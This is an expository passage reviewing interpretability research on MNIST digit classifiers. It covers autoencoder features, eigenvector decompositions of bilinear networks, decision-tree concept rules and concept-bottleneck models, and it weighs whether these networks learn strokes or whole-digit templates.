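The method of Ayonrinde and colleagues can also replace a network's activations with the autoencoder's reconstruction and limit how much worse the network performs, instead of limiting the error in the pixels. They describe this option but did not use it for digits. In the last hidden layer of a good classifier, ten features might be enough, one for each digit, with exactly one active at a time. Encoding them separately would take 10H(0.1) = 4.69 bits. A dictionary of strokes would have to use bits on differences that no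 longer affect the answer. So the same principle that favours strokes in the images could favour whole digits in this layer, which would fit the templates in Anthropic's digit note. It might still favour strokes in the first hidden layer, before the network has computed the answer.

Detecting parts could also help a classifier. Let u be 1 if a digit has an upper loop and 0 otherwise, and let l be the same for a lower loop. The scores u + l − 0.5 for 8, u − l for 9 and l − u for 6 always rank the correct digit first among these three. If each loop comes in ten styles, 20 loop features are enough to do this for every combination, while one template per combination would take 120, and a small network has few neurons to spare. But a network that uses whole-digit templates doesn't need all 120. One blurred template can cover many styles of 8, since the classifier doesn't have to identify the style.

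Makhzani and Frey found some evidence that strokes help in recognizing digits. After training their autoencoders, they kept the features fixed and trained a classifier without a hidden layer on them. Its error was 7.20% on raw pixels, 1.54% on the features learned with k = 40, 1.35% with k = 25 and 2.10% with k = 10. The stroke-like features did better than the near-complete digits learned with k = 10, though even those did far better than pixels.

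A smaller k changes both the shape of the features and the number of them that the classifier can use, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of shape. Makhzani and Frey got their best result by giving the classifier the 75 largest activations, three times as many as the autoencoder had used in training. Some of the disadvantage at k = 10 may therefore come from having too few active features rather than from the features' resemblance to whole digits. The features also came from an autoencoder, so the experiment does not show whether a classifier would have learned them by itself.

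In 2010, Erhan and colleagues trained networks with two hidden layers to restore noisy digits before training them to name the digits. This lowered the average test error from 1.77% to 1.37%. Features for modelling the images evidently helped, but networks trained only on the labels did not reach an equally good solution, so a network can fail to learn features that would help it classify digits.

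When Erhan and colleagues varied the size of the hidden layers from 25 to 800 neurons, the extra training helped networks with large layers but made those with small layers worse. They suggest that only a few of the ways digits vary matter for the label, and that a small layer may use up its neurons representing the others. Most of the networks researchers have searched for strokes have between 10 and 64 neurons in a layer, at or below the bottom of that range. In networks that small, the features that best describe an image may leave too little room for those that help identify the digit.

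## Reading strokes directly from the weights of a bilinear network

Learning a dictionary requires examples, either images or activations, so it is hard to tell whether its features belong to the network or to the data. In a bilinear network, features can be found from the weights alone. *Bilinear MLPs Enable Weight-Based Mechanistic Interpretability* (Pearce, Dooms and colleagues, 2024) trains digit classifiers that use multiplication instead of a rectifier. (An MLP, or multi-layer perceptron, is a fully connected network.) Each logit is exactly a weighted sum of squares, and each square contains one pattern that can be drawn as an image.

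### From products to squares

A *bilinear layer* computes two weighted sums of its input for every hidden neuron and multiplies them. Its activations are

h = (Wx) ⊙ (Vx)

where x is the input, W and V are two weight matrices of the same size, and ⊙ multiplies two lists entry by entry. For a single neuron *a* this means

hₐ = (Σᵢ Wₐᵢ xᵢ) (Σⱼ Vₐⱼ xⱼ)

Multiplying out the brackets gives one term for each pair of inputs xᵢ and xⱼ, with weight WₐᵢVₐⱼ. The logit of digit *k* adds up the activations with outgoing weights Pₖₐ, so it is a sum over pairs as well:

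sₖ = Σᵢⱼ Qᵢⱼ xᵢ xⱼ, where Qᵢⱼ = Σₐ Pₖₐ Wₐᵢ Vₐⱼ

The numbers Qᵢⱼ form the *interaction matrix* Q of digit *k*. Q has one weight for each pair of pixels. It is the same for every image, unlike the effective weights of a rectified network.

Part of Q is redundant. Since x₁x₂ and x₂x₁ are the same number, Q₁₂ and Q₂₁ affect the logit only through their sum. If Q₁₂ is 5 and Q₂₁ is −3, the pair contributes 2x₁x₂, as it would if both entries were 1. Replacing every entry with the average of itself and its mirror image therefore leaves the logit unchanged, and gives the symmetric part ½(Q + Qᵀ). The remainder, ½(Q − Qᵀ), has opposite numbers in mirrored positions, so their contributions cancel for any image.

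Symmetric matrices have a convenient property, known as the spectral theorem. For each one there is a set of patterns v₁, v₂ and so on, all of length 1 and at right angles to one another, that turn the sum over pairs into a sum of squares:

sₖ = Σᵢ λᵢ (vᵢ · x)²

The patterns are the *eigenvectors* of Q, and the numbers λᵢ are its *eigenvalues*. The product vᵢ · x measures how well the input matches pattern i. A pattern with a positive eigenvalue can only raise the logit, and one with a negative eigenvalue can only lower it. For an input of norm ‖x‖, pattern i changes the logit by at most |λᵢ| ‖x‖², so it makes sense to look first at the patterns whose eigenvalues are largest in absolute value.

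### A layer that multiplies two pixels

The smallest useful example has two pixels and one neuron, which computes x₁x₂. Its weights are (1, 0) in W and (0, 1) in V, so Q has a single nonzero entry, Q₁₂ = 1. Averaging it with its mirror image gives ½ in both positions. The eigenvectors are (1, 1)/√2, with eigenvalue ½, and (1, −1)/√2, with eigenvalue −½. The logit becomes

½ ((x₁ + x₂)/√2)² − ½ ((x₁ − x₂)/√2)² = ¼ (x₁ + x₂)² − ¼ (x₁ − x₂)² = x₁x₂

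| Pixels (x₁, x₂) | Term for (1, 1)/√2 | Term for (1, −1)/√2 | Logit |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| (1, 0) | 0.25 | −0.25 | 0 |
| (0, 1) | 0.25 | −0.25 | 0 |
| (0.5, 1) | 0.56 | −0.06 | 0.5 |

The neuron responds only when both pixels have ink, but neither eigenvector does this alone. The first also responds to a single inked pixel, and the second cancels that response. In a larger network, too, a picture of one eigenvector doesn't show which of its responses the others cancel.

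The second eigenvector responds most when exactly one pixel has ink, no matter which. Pearce and colleagues compare this to the logical operation XOR, "one or the other but not both". An eigenvector's picture has positive and negative regions. Ink in only one of them gives a large square, while ink in both cancels. Which region counts as positive is arbitrary, because v and −v give the same square.

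### Strokes, whole digits and strokes a digit lacks

The digit network of Pearce and colleagues first turns each image into 512 numbers, each a weighted sum of the pixels, and feeds these to the bilinear layer. Each digit therefore has 512 eigenvectors, which are weighted combinations of those numbers. The researchers use the first set of weights to map an eigenvector back to the pixels, where it can be drawn as an ordinary weight image.

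Only a small fraction of the eigenvalues are large. The eigenvector with the largest positive eigenvalue usually shows either a curve segment typical of its digit or a rough prototype of the whole digit. For 5, the first two eigenvectors with positive eigenvalues respond to the horizontal bar at the top, in two different positions, and the next two respond to the bottom segment. Those with negative eigenvalues are harder to interpret but mostly mark strokes that a 5 lacks, such as an upward curve in the upper right, where a 5 has its bar.

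The eigenvectors for other digits are similarly mixed. The first positive eigenvector for 2 matches the bottom of the digit, while the second positive one for 6 matches a whole 6. The first negative one for 4 marks a piece that would turn the 4 into a 9. The paper's closing discussion describes the digit eigenvectors as edge detectors for strokes, a description that leaves out the ones that look like whole digits.

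*Weight-based Decomposition* (Pearce, Dooms and Rigg, 2024), an earlier paper on the same method, found more whole digits. It showed the leading eigenvectors for 0 to 6. Those for 0, 2, 3 and 6 looked like complete digits, while those for 4 and 5 emphasised parts. But Pearce, Dooms and Rigg ranked the eigenvectors by average activation instead of by eigenvalue, and they point out that this favours complete digits, which overlap with more of the ink. This choice may largely explain the difference between the two papers.

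The eigenvectors for 1 resemble the two-pixel example. In the earlier paper, the three test images that most strongly activated the first positive eigenvector for 1 were all 4s. The first negative eigenvector responds to horizontal lines in the middle of the image, where a 4 has its crossbar. Pearce and colleagues expect the two to cancel on 4s, but don't report measuring this. If so, the network recognises a 1 partly by the absence of a crossbar, and a picture of the first positive eigenvector would be misleading on its own.

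This resembles the idea, from the pruned network discussed earlier, that networks recognise digits partly by ruling others out. We can check this for any single image because every term in a sum of squares is known exactly. Pearce and colleagues did so for a badly drawn 5. The positive terms were about equally large for 5, 6 and 8, and the network got the answer right because the negative terms lowered the logit for 5 by far the least. The negative terms mattered little for a 2 that the network mistook for a 7, though two images can't show which case is typical. The 2 had a rather flat top stroke and a rather steep diagonal, so it matched the leading positive eigenvector for 7 better than those for 2.

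### Retraining, trimming and noise

When Soucy retrained the ten-neuron network described earlier, the shapes in its weights changed each time. Eigenvectors are more stable. Pearce and colleagues trained five networks of each size and compared their leading eigenvectors by cosine similarity, which is 1 for two patterns pointing in the same direction and 0 for two at right angles. The similarity was between 0.8 and 0.9, depending on the size of the network, and tended to be higher in larger ones.

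In the earlier paper, Pearce and colleagues compared each eigenvector with its best match in the other network, rather than with the one of equal rank. Among networks with 300 numbers per image, the top five or so eigenvectors for each digit had a similarity of about 0.9. Networks with only 30 numbers per image had a similarity of 0.5 to 0.6 to the larger ones, but the patterns for the digit 3 still looked alike.

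This agreement makes it unlikely that the patterns are accidents of one training run. It doesn't prove that the network uses them as its units of computation, because all these networks learned from the same digits and the method always picks patterns the same way.

Deleting all but the leading eigenvectors gives more direct evidence that they matter. The test keeps only the few with the largest eigenvalues for each digit and measures the network's accuracy on the test images. With ten per digit, counting positive and negative together, the earlier paper reports a drop in accuracy of less than one percentage point. The later paper reports a drop of only about 0.01% with a handful of eigenvectors. The network can therefore classify MNIST digits almost as accurately with a hundred eigenvectors or fewer in total. This is a causal test of the whole set, but it doesn't show what any one eigenvector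 contributes.

Pearce and colleagues also used the eigenvectors to design changes to the images. These changes lowered accuracy more than shuffled versions of the same changes did, and they pushed predictions towards a chosen digit.

The pictures are this clear only because of how the networks were trained. Ordinary training produces speckled eigenvectors with large values near the edges of the image, where few digits have ink. In both papers, adding random noise during training removed these flaws. In the earlier paper, it also raised accuracy from 98.05% to 98.34%. Adding weight decay, a penalty on large weights, made the pictures even cleaner but brought accuracy back down to its original level.

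Ordinary training hardly corrects the weights for pixels at the edges of the image because those pixels are blank. Adding noise to the training images makes these weights disturb the logit on every image, so training shrinks them and the edges become cleaner.

Pearce and colleagues found that stronger noise made the patterns more like digits. Noise itself may favour large patterns over short strokes. When a pattern adds up n inked pixels, the signal grows as n, but independent noise on those pixels grows only as √n. A pattern covering 100 inked pixels is therefore about 2.2 times less sensitive to noise than one covering 20. If this effect is strong, a network trained on noisy images could learn whole-digit patterns even though strokes would have worked as well on clean images.

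The effect on the number of eigenvectors is less clear. The main text of the paper says that more noise concentrates the logits in fewer eigenvectors, but an appendix reports the opposite. There, the researchers estimated the number of important eigenvalues as

N = (Σ |λᵢ|)² / Σ λᵢ²

Four equal eigenvalues give N = 4, while 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1 give about 1.9. N rose with noise and fell with weight decay. The appendix is the more reliable of the two because it reports a measurement. It suggests that noise leads to more eigenvectors, each more specialised, and that weight decay limits their number.

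By contrast, randomly shifting the training images by up to 7 pixels in each direction made the same pattern appear in several eigenvectors at different places, much like the copies of the ring neuron described earlier.

### A network with a known answer

So far, nobody knows the right description of these networks, so we can't check the pictures against it. The answer is known for a puzzle that the researcher Stephen Casper published in February 2023 to test interpretability methods. The puzzle was a convolutional network that sorted MNIST digits into two classes by a secret rule, with a test accuracy of 95.58%. Participants had the network and the images but not the labels. Casper also gave them one clue, a picture of a 1.

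Stefan Heimersheim and Marius Hobbhahn solved it in several steps. The network had 200 neurons in its last hidden layer and two outputs, and only the difference between the outputs mattered. They plotted each image using the two directions in which the activations of these neurons varied most, and the images formed a V. Images near the corner belonged to one class, and images along both arms belonged to the other. They then computed the image that activated each neuron most strongly. Some of these looked like a 1, and others looked like a 1 with ink and background swapped.

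The clue image lay at the tip of one arm. After some unsuccessful guesses, they tried its negative, in which every pixel value t becomes 1 − t, and it landed at the tip of the other arm. The rule, as they reconstructed it, compares an image's overlap with the 1 to its overlap with the negative. If x is the image and t the clue, the difference is

Σ xᵢtᵢ − Σ xᵢ(1 − tᵢ) = 2 Σ xᵢ(tᵢ − ½)

Images with a very high or very low value belong to one class, and those in between belong to the other. An image can get a low value by having plenty of ink where the 1 has none, so it doesn't need to be an inverted 1. The digit with the lowest value was a 0. The reconstructed rule matched the network on 96.2% of the images, and Casper confirmed the solution.

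They also tested this causally by switching off groups of neurons. They sorted the neurons into 48 that detect the 1, 31 that detect its negative and 121 that do nothing. To switch a neuron off, they set it to its lowest value in the dataset rather than to zero, because the resting value of the 31 neurons is below zero. On images close to the negative, switching off the 31 neurons reduced the network's accuracy to chance, while switching off the 48 made hardly any difference. On images close to the 1, the effects were reversed.

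Pearce and colleagues could not apply their method to Casper's network because it has no bilinear layer, so they trained a bilinear network on the same task and decomposed the difference between its two outputs. One eigenvalue was large and positive, and the others were close to zero. Its eigenvector v, drawn as an image, showed the target 1 in one colour and the surroundings in the other. If an input image x matches the 1, v · x is strongly positive, and if it matches the negative of the 1, v · x is strongly negative. The square of v · x is large in both cases, so this single eigenvector performs the function of the two groups of neurons in Casper's network.

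Unlike the other digit networks, this one needed biases, which can be included by adding an input that is always 1. Each eigenvector then has an extra entry c, and its term becomes λ(v · x + c)². The entry c moves the middle of the band to the correct position, and a constant sets the threshold. Without biases, the network learned other quadratic regularities in the images that did not carry over to new ones. Two smaller eigenvectors seemed to fit chance patterns in the training set and disappeared with stronger regularisation.

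The result is convincing, and it took far fewer steps than the original solution. But the task suits the method unusually well. A rule that accepts both very high and very low values is almost a squared function, so a bilinear layer can express it with one eigenvector. The secret rule also uses a template, since it compares the image with one particular 1. The test shows that the method can find a template when the network uses one, but not that it would find strokes if a network used those.

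### What right angles do to strokes and templates

A sum of squares is exact, but it isn't the only exact one. The spectral theorem chooses the one whose patterns are at right angles, and nothing in the training makes a network prefer such patterns. A small calculation shows how much this can matter. Suppose the logit for 5 is really

s = (a · x)² + (b · x)²

where a and b are two strokes of length 1 that share some pixels, with a · b = 0.6. Since they are not at right angles, they can't both be eigenvectors. The eigenvectors point along a + b, with eigenvalue 1 + 0.6 = 1.6, and along a − b, with eigenvalue 1 − 0.6 = 0.4.

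If a is the top bar of a 5 and b is the short stem that meets it, a + b shows the two strokes joined. With more overlapping strokes, the leading eigenvector could look like most of a digit, even though each squared term in the network's calculation contained only one stroke.

A network that has only whole-digit templates can also appear to have stroke detectors. Let a and b be two templates of a whole 5 that differ only in the height of the top bar. Then a + b looks like a typical 5 with a thick bar. In a − b, everything the templates share cancels, leaving the bar with positive weights at one height and negative weights at the other, which looks like a stroke detector.

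So whether a picture shows a stroke or a whole digit doesn't prove whether the network uses strokes or templates, but some patterns fit one explanation better. For 5, even the first eigenvector shows the top bar instead of a whole 5, which the two-template example can't explain.

(The right angles hold between the mixtures of 512 numbers, not between the pictures, which may overlap. Decomposing the same logit directly in terms of pixels would give right angles between the pictures, different patterns and the same logit.)

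Pearce and colleagues say that requiring eigenvectors to be at right angles is likely to be a problem when many eigenvalues are large, and that an eigenvector isn't guaranteed to have a single meaning. Their earlier paper gives the example of the second positive eigenvector for 1, which has a 1 with one slant in its positive region and a 1 with a different slant in its negative region. Either slant raises the logit, because squaring removes the sign. The eigenvector matches two ways of writing a 1, so it isn't strictly a template.

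The same researchers suggest a more extreme case, in which every digit fills only one quadrant of the image. They would expect the eigenvectors to contain a separate pattern for each quadrant.

*Finding Manifolds With Bilinear Autoencoders* (Dooms and Gauderis, 2025) builds autoencoders from the same kind of squares and lists this symmetry as one way they differ from rectified features. The symmetry can help when a network stores a concept in both directions along one line, since a rectified dictionary would need two entries for it.

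The eigenvectors are also ambiguous in a way the pictures don't show. Adding the same matrix to the interaction matrices of all ten digits changes the eigenvectors but not the network's answer, because every logit shifts equally. Weight decay presumably keeps this shared part small. Still, the eigenvectors for 5 describe only the logit of 5, so a pattern in them may also be present for every other digit and have no effect on the network's choice. In Casper's task, the researchers avoided this problem by decomposing the difference between the outputs.

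A network can have several exact descriptions. *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability* (Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues, 2026) proposes preferring the most concise decomposition that stays faithful to the network. It argues that with a poor decomposition, people can understand each part perfectly and still not understand the whole. The proposal is close to the previous section's argument about description length, but here the description is of the network's own calculation instead of a set of images. The paper is theoretical and doesn't apply the criterion to digits.

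### Patterns that serve several digits

The main analysis decomposes each digit's logit separately, so each eigenvector belongs to one digit. A top bar found for 5 is therefore only known to be part of a 5 until someone shows that other digits use the same pattern. A network could compute one top bar and use it for both 5 and 7, but the method would list it twice, mixed with different strokes each time. Eigenvectors of different digits do overlap noticeably in these networks, so they respond to some of the same ink.

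Pearce and colleagues describe a variant that looks for sharing directly. It searches for the weighted combination of logits, rather than starting from a single digit, whose interaction matrix has the largest entries overall, then for the next largest at right angles to the first, and so on. One can then break each matrix down into eigenvectors as before.

In the MNIST network, the most important combination separated 1, 4 and 7, which have a prominent vertical line, from digits with a prominent horizontal one, mainly 5. The second also contrasted horizontal with vertical lines, but mostly in the top half, and split the digits by the direction of the top stroke. Later combinations highlighted pieces of digits that seemed meaningful but were harder to describe.

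These patterns come closer to parts than anything in the digit-by-digit analysis, because each one changes the logits of several digits. However, a single digit such as 5 or 6 dominates some of the combinations. The right-angle requirement now applies to both the combinations and their eigenvectors. The interpretation rests on looking at pictures, and the researchers found the results no easier to interpret than those for single digits. They report no test in which removing a shared pattern affected the digits it should and no others.

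A follow-up paper, *Bilinear autoencoders find interpretable manifolds* (Dooms, Wiggins and colleagues, 2026), describes a form that might suit strokes better. One kind of feature is a weighted sum of a few squares, and all features draw their patterns from one shared dictionary, in which the patterns need not be at right angles to each other. For digits, this would give one list of strokes and, for each digit, a short list of which strokes count for or against it. If the strokes were short and a few of them each served several digits, that would be good evidence that the network had learned parts. The researchers applied the method to language models, not to digits.

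### More layers and ordinary networks

With two bilinear layers, one can decompose the second layer first and then treat each of its eigenvectors as a new output of the first. In the earlier paper, Pearce and colleagues did this for an MNIST network. Each digit typically had one large positive and one large negative eigenvalue in the second layer. For 6, the first-layer patterns that contributed to the eigenvector with the positive eigenvalue contained sharp lines specific to a 6, while some of those that contributed to the eigenvector with the negative eigenvalue were vague shapes resembling a 6.

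The researchers suggest that vague 6-like patterns count against 6 because this helps to reject near misses. A shape that only roughly resembles a 6 activates the vague patterns and loses points, while a real 6 also activates the sharp ones and gains more than it loses. The researchers saw this pattern across the digits but did not test the explanation. The approach also quickly becomes unwieldy. With 300 numbers per image, two layers give up to 300 × 300 = 90,000 first-layer patterns for each digit.

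In *Compositionality Unlocks Deep Interpretable Models*, Dooms, Gauderis and colleagues (2025) found a way to handle three layers. They trained a bilinear network on SVHN, a dataset of photographed house numbers that is much harder than MNIST. It classified 85.4% of the test images correctly, compared with 87.3% for a rectified network of the same depth and 23% for a model without hidden layers. They then rewrote the weights so that the most important directions in each layer came first, which let them delete about 70% of the directions without losing accuracy.

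The first two layers were almost linear, so the researchers had a simple way to trace the last layer's eigenvectors back to the image. The first positive eigenvector for a digit was often a prototype, and the second showed its most prominent stroke. A negative eigenvector for 5 marked a stroke that would close the top and turn the digit into a 9. For one 3 that looked rather like a 9, the strongest positive term favoured 9, but many small negative terms against 9 tipped the result to 3.

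The two-template example also produces a prototype followed by a stroke, so the order of the pictures is not evidence of a hierarchy from digits to strokes. This doesn't mean that the house-number network uses templates. The first layer's basic patterns, which can be used for any of the ten digits, included both rough digits and local edge detectors.

Bilinear layers are still unusual outside such experiments. The survey *Tensor Methods for Language Models* (2026) notes that deployed language models use gated layers with a nonlinear function and that bilinear layers require new training, although Pearce and colleagues converted an existing text model by training it further. For digits, the more pressing question is whether an ordinary ReLU network behaves like a bilinear one.

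In *Converting MLPs into Polynomials in Closed Form*, Belrose and Rigg (2025) found the quadratic function that best approximated an MNIST network with one hidden layer of rectified neurons. This function, which uses only single pixels and products of two pixels, accounted for over 95% of the variation in the network's outputs. They measured the fit on artificial images with the same averages and correlations as the real digits, so it may be somewhat worse on real handwriting.

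Its interaction matrices also have eigenvectors, and Belrose and Rigg followed the leading one for the digit 3 during a long training run. A recognisable 3 emerged from the noise, was clearest between about 4,000 and 16,000 training steps, and later developed artefacts as the network began to overfit. This eigenvector shows a whole digit from a rectified network, but they plotted only one class, chosen at random, and the doubts about right angles also apply here.

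They also fitted a simpler function without any products, which consists of ten weight images, and reduced these images to ten patterns at right angles to each other, ordered by importance. When they erased the first four patterns from every test image, the original rectified network's accuracy fell below 50%. When they erased all ten, its accuracy was close to chance, though people could still read the digits. The network thus depends heavily on ten patterns in a 784-pixel image. The patterns needn't be templates to have this effect, because erasing one also weakens every stroke detector that overlaps with it.

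## Testing for circles and building classifiers from shared strokes

The methods described so far find features first, and researchers then decide whether the features look like strokes. Researchers can also start from a named part. For example, to learn whether a network detects circles, they can label images by whether they contain a circle and look for neurons that predict the label. They can also design a network that has to classify digits using shared parts, and measure its accuracy.

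### From labelled images to rules

*Feature-guided analysis*, a method from 2023, looks for parts that people define in advance. Its developers tried it on a network that follows the centre line of a runway and on one that detects objects in street scenes. Formica, Gregis and colleagues (2025) replicated the work with MNIST networks, among others, in *Feature-Guided Analysis of Neural Networks*. The method has five steps.

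1. Run the images through the trained network and record the activations in a chosen layer.
2. Label each image by whether it has the feature, such as a circle.
3. Train a decision tree to predict the label from the activations. Each fork in the tree compares one neuron's activation with a threshold.
4. Keep only those end points of the tree where every training image has the feature, and write the path to each one as a rule.
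5. Choose the rule that covers the most training images.

In the paper's illustration, one rule is that the feature is present if neuron 15 is at most 0.68 and neuron 9 is at most 0.34. All 212 images covered by this rule have the feature.

Two numbers describe how good a rule is. *Precision* is the share of the images covered by the rule that really have the feature, and *recall* is the share of the images with the feature that the rule covers:

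precision = TP / (TP + FP), recall = TP / (TP + FN)

TP (true positives) is the number of images with the feature that the rule covers, FP (false positives) is the number without the feature that it covers, and FN (false negatives) is the number with the feature that it misses. *Ensembles-based Feature Guided Analysis* (Formica, Zanenga and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with 4,000 images that have the feature and 3,203 that don't. One rule covers 2,900 images with the feature and 31 without it, so its precision is 98.94% and its recall is 72.5%. Another rule from the same tree covers 1,100 with the feature and 221 without it, so its precision is 83.27% and its recall is 27.5%. Each image follows only one path through the tree, so the two rules never cover the same image and their recalls add up. Together they cover all 4,000 images with the feature, with a precision of 94.1%.

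The main MNIST network in the replication has two convolutional layers, a hidden layer of 128 neurons and ten outputs. These are some of its results on the test images:

| Feature | Digits | Conditions in the rule | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digit 1 | 1 | 15 | 99.90% | 90.17% |
| Digit 7 | 7 | 27 | 99.81% | 52.87% |
| Line | 1, 4, 7 | 10 | 100% | 28.73% |
| Circle | 0, 6, 8, 9 | 52 | 99.03% | 30.16% |
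| Average of 14 features | | 23.4 | 99.63% | 60.30% |

When the circle rule applies, it is almost always right, but it misses about seven in ten of the images it should find. The high precision comes largely from step 4, which guarantees 100% precision on the training images.

The low recall is not evidence that the network lacks a circle detector, because a single rule can have low recall even when a feature is perfectly clear from the activations of many neurons together. Suppose two neurons have activations spread evenly between 0 and 1, and a circle is present exactly when a₁ + a₂ > 1. A rule can only set a threshold for each neuron separately. The best rule without false positives is a₁ > 0.5 and a₂ > 0.5, which covers a quarter of all images, or half of those with a circle. With three neurons and a threshold of 1.5 for their sum, the best recall drops to 25%.

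Recall also depends on the network and the training run. The circle rule's recall was 39.13% in a second network and 50.25% in a third, and it rose to 70.73% when the researchers retrained the third network. In the follow-up, combining the ten best rules for the original network raised recall for circles from 34.10% to 70.93%, while precision fell only from 99.63% to 98.41%. (The 34.10% differs from the 30.16% in the replication, which built the tree without the digits that the network misclassified.) But such combinations are hard to read, because they needed an average of about 780 conditions to cover 95% of the training images that had a given feature.

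### What the label "circle" records

In the replication, "circle" means that the digit is a 0, 6, 8 or 9, and Formica and colleagues say in the follow-up that they derived all the labels automatically from the digit classes. Nobody checked the images for circles, so a 6 with an open bowl counts as having one, while a 4 with a closed top doesn't. According to the replication, an earlier study by Crabbé and van der Schaar (2022), *Concept Activation Regions*, also defined a "loop" by digit class, but included the 2. Only some people write a 2 with a small loop at the lower left, so neither list can be right for every image.

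The rule may thus detect digits instead of circles. The published rule for "line" does detect digits instead of lines. Its first condition concerns neuron 7 in the last of the chosen layers, and its last concerns neuron 4 in the same layer. This layer holds the ten logits, and the rules for 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 and 8 each start with the neuron of the same number. The line rule is therefore based on the network's final scores for the digits 7 and 4.

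The rule for the digit 1 would cover more of the images labelled "line" than the line rule does. The test set has 3,145 of these images, made up of 1,135 1s, 982 4s and 1,028 7s. Finding 90.17% of the 1s and nothing else would cover about 32.5% of them, compared with 28.73% for the line rule. The circle rule does cover more than one digit, because no single digit makes up more than 26% of the images labelled "circle". But a rule that covers some 0s and some 6s does not necessarily respond to anything they have in common.

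In their replication, Formica and colleagues ran the method on all 375 combinations of two, three or four digits, using the retrained third network. The highest recall on the training images was 98.09%, for 0 and 6, while 1 and 6 reached 94.29%. "Circle" reached only 69.78%. None of the groups the researchers had chosen for visual similarity was in the top ten, and they take this as a sign that the network's reasoning does not follow human reasoning.

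That goes a little too far, since the top ten also included two pairs that do look alike, 4 and 9, and 1 and 7. But the comparison clearly shows that the method can find a precise rule for two digits with no obvious shape in common. A classifier has to separate all ten digits, so its late layers contain enough information to identify almost any group of them. We would therefore expect a precise rule for 0, 6, 8 and 9 even if the network had never detected a loop.

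More flexible methods have the same problem. Crabbé and van der Schaar point out that a concept can be present in several separate clusters of activations. Suppose the average activations for 0, 1, 8 and 7 lie at the four corners of a square, in that order. A straight line can cut off any one corner, so a linear output layer can identify each digit. But 0 and 8 are at opposite corners, and no straight line can separate them from 1 and 7. Crabbé and van der Schaar therefore drop the requirement that a concept correspond to a single direction. They measure how close an image's activations h are to examples with and without the concept:

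ρ(h) = (1/N) Σₙ κ(h, hₙ⁺) − (1/N) Σₙ κ(h, hₙ⁻)

Here hₙ⁺ are the activations for N examples with the concept, hₙ⁻ are those for N examples without it, and κ is a function that is larger for activations that are closer together. In practice, a classifier based on the same idea draws a region around the examples with the concept. The region may consist of several pieces, which solves the problem of the square. However, if the label "loop" comes from the digit class, the region can enclose the cluster for each digit listed as having a loop, whether or not the network detects loops.

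### Open and closed versions of the same digit

To separate loops from digits, one needs images in which the two don't always go together. A 0 with a small gap is still a 0 but has no closed loop, and a 2 with a looped corner has a loop but is still a 2. A rule that detects loops and a rule that detects the four digits would respond differently:

| Image | Rule that detects loops | Rule that detects 0, 6, 8 and 9 |
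|---|---|---|
| Closed 0 | applies | applies |
| 0 with a gap | does not apply | applies |
| 2 with a plain corner | does not apply | does not apply |
| 2 with a looped corner | applies | does not apply |

Many of these images are already in MNIST, and a simple program can find them. It treats every pixel above some level of grey as ink, then fills the background from the edge of the image, like a paint bucket tool. If any blank pixels remain, the ink encloses them and the digit has a loop. With these loop labels, one could calculate the recall of the existing circle rule separately for open and closed 0s, or train a new decision tree on whether a digit has a loop.

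The 2 is a better test for circles than the 4, because a 4 with a closed top looks more like a 9, and a rule that detects 9s might apply to it for that reason alone. A test that uses 4s should at least leave out any that the network mistakes for 9s.

One could also edit the images by filling a six-pixel gap in a 0 one pixel at a time and recording the activations at each step. A neuron that only adds up ink along a ring, like the ring detector discussed earlier, would respond a little more strongly with each pixel, while a loop detector should respond mainly to the last one. As a control, one would add six pixels along the outside of the stroke, where they close nothing. Such small changes hardly disturb the centring. For example, adding three pixels of ink 8 pixels from the centre of a digit with 100 pixels of ink moves its centre of mass by about a quarter of a pixel.

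*Attack logics, not outputs* (Dankworth, Mächtle and colleagues, 2026) comes close to this test. They drew circles, semicircles, lines and crossings on images the size of MNIST digits and labelled them by shape rather than by digit. They then trained a linear classifier for each shape on the activations of digit networks, without changing the networks' weights. These labels avoid the main flaw of the circle rule. But a digit network is never trained on isolated semicircles, so its activations on one may be a poor guide to how it handles the semicircles in a 3. Open and closed versions of real digits would be closer to the training images.

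Even a network that passed the test might not use its loop detector to classify digits. Dankworth and colleagues combine their concepts into logical rules, such as "if a sign is red and octagonal, it is a stop sign", and measure how often a network's outputs agree with them. They warn that agreement doesn't show that the network uses the rule. A rule of the form "if A, then B" holds automatically when the network never detects A. They also trained networks on traffic signs with a small coloured rectangle that revealed the class, and note that such a network can agree with the rules while relying on the rectangle. To test whether a network uses its loop detector, one would have to change the activations that represent the loop and check whether the logits for 0, 6, 8 and 9 fall.

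### A classifier limited to twenty concepts

BotCL (Bottleneck Concept Learner), which Wang, Li and colleagues (2023) present in *Learning Bottleneck Concepts in Image Classification*, has to use its learned features to classify an image because its final layer receives nothing else. That layer's input is a short list of numbers, one for each *concept*. The network learns the concepts along with the classification task, without being told what they should be, and on MNIST it has 20 of them.

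A convolutional network first turns the image into a grid of positions, with a list of features at each one. Every concept k has its own learned vector, and the network compares this vector with the features at each position m. The result is an attention value aₖₘ between 0 and 1, which indicates how strongly the concept appears at that position. The activation of the concept adds these up:

tₖ = tanh(Σₘ aₖₘ)

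The tanh function keeps the activation below 1. Attention values that add up to 0, 1, or 3 give activations of 0, 0.76, or 0.995, respectively. Each digit's score is a weighted sum of the 20 activations, without a bias. A map of the attention values shows where in the image the network detected the concept.

Training on the labels alone wouldn't necessarily make the concepts readable, so Wang and colleagues add four other terms to the training objective:

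- *Reconstruction:* a second network has to redraw the image from the 20 activations.
- *Consistency:* the features at the places where a concept appears should be similar from image to image.
- *Distinctiveness:* different concepts should have different features.
- *Quantization:* each activation should be close to 0 or 1.

With the reconstruction term, BotCL classified 98.3% of the MNIST test digits correctly, compared with 98.8% for an ordinary convolutional network, LeNet. Restricting the classifier to 20 concepts therefore raised the error rate by about 40%, from 1.2% to 1.7%.

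Wang and colleagues show the five concepts that are active most often, and 0 and 9 differ in only one of them. Both digits have concepts 3, 4 and 5, but the 9 also has concept 2, at the lower end of its stem. When the researchers set concept 2 to zero for a 9 and had the second network redraw the image, the result looked like a 0.

This is a causal test, and its result fits the description of a 9 as a loop with a stem. But removing the stem from a 9 would probably leave a small loop in the upper half of the image, not a 0. The second network has presumably learned to draw a 0 whenever it gets concepts 3, 4 and 5 without concept 2. The same could happen with concepts that have nothing to do with strokes. Four on-off signals allow 16 combinations, more than enough for ten digits. If the code for 9 were 1011 and the code for 0 were 0011, switching off the first signal would turn any 9 into a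 0, even if that signal represented no particular part of the digit.

The attention maps are the better evidence for parts, because each concept tends to appear on the same pattern in different images, including images of different digits. They aren't conclusive, though, because the convolutional layers have already combined information at each position from the surrounding patch of the image.

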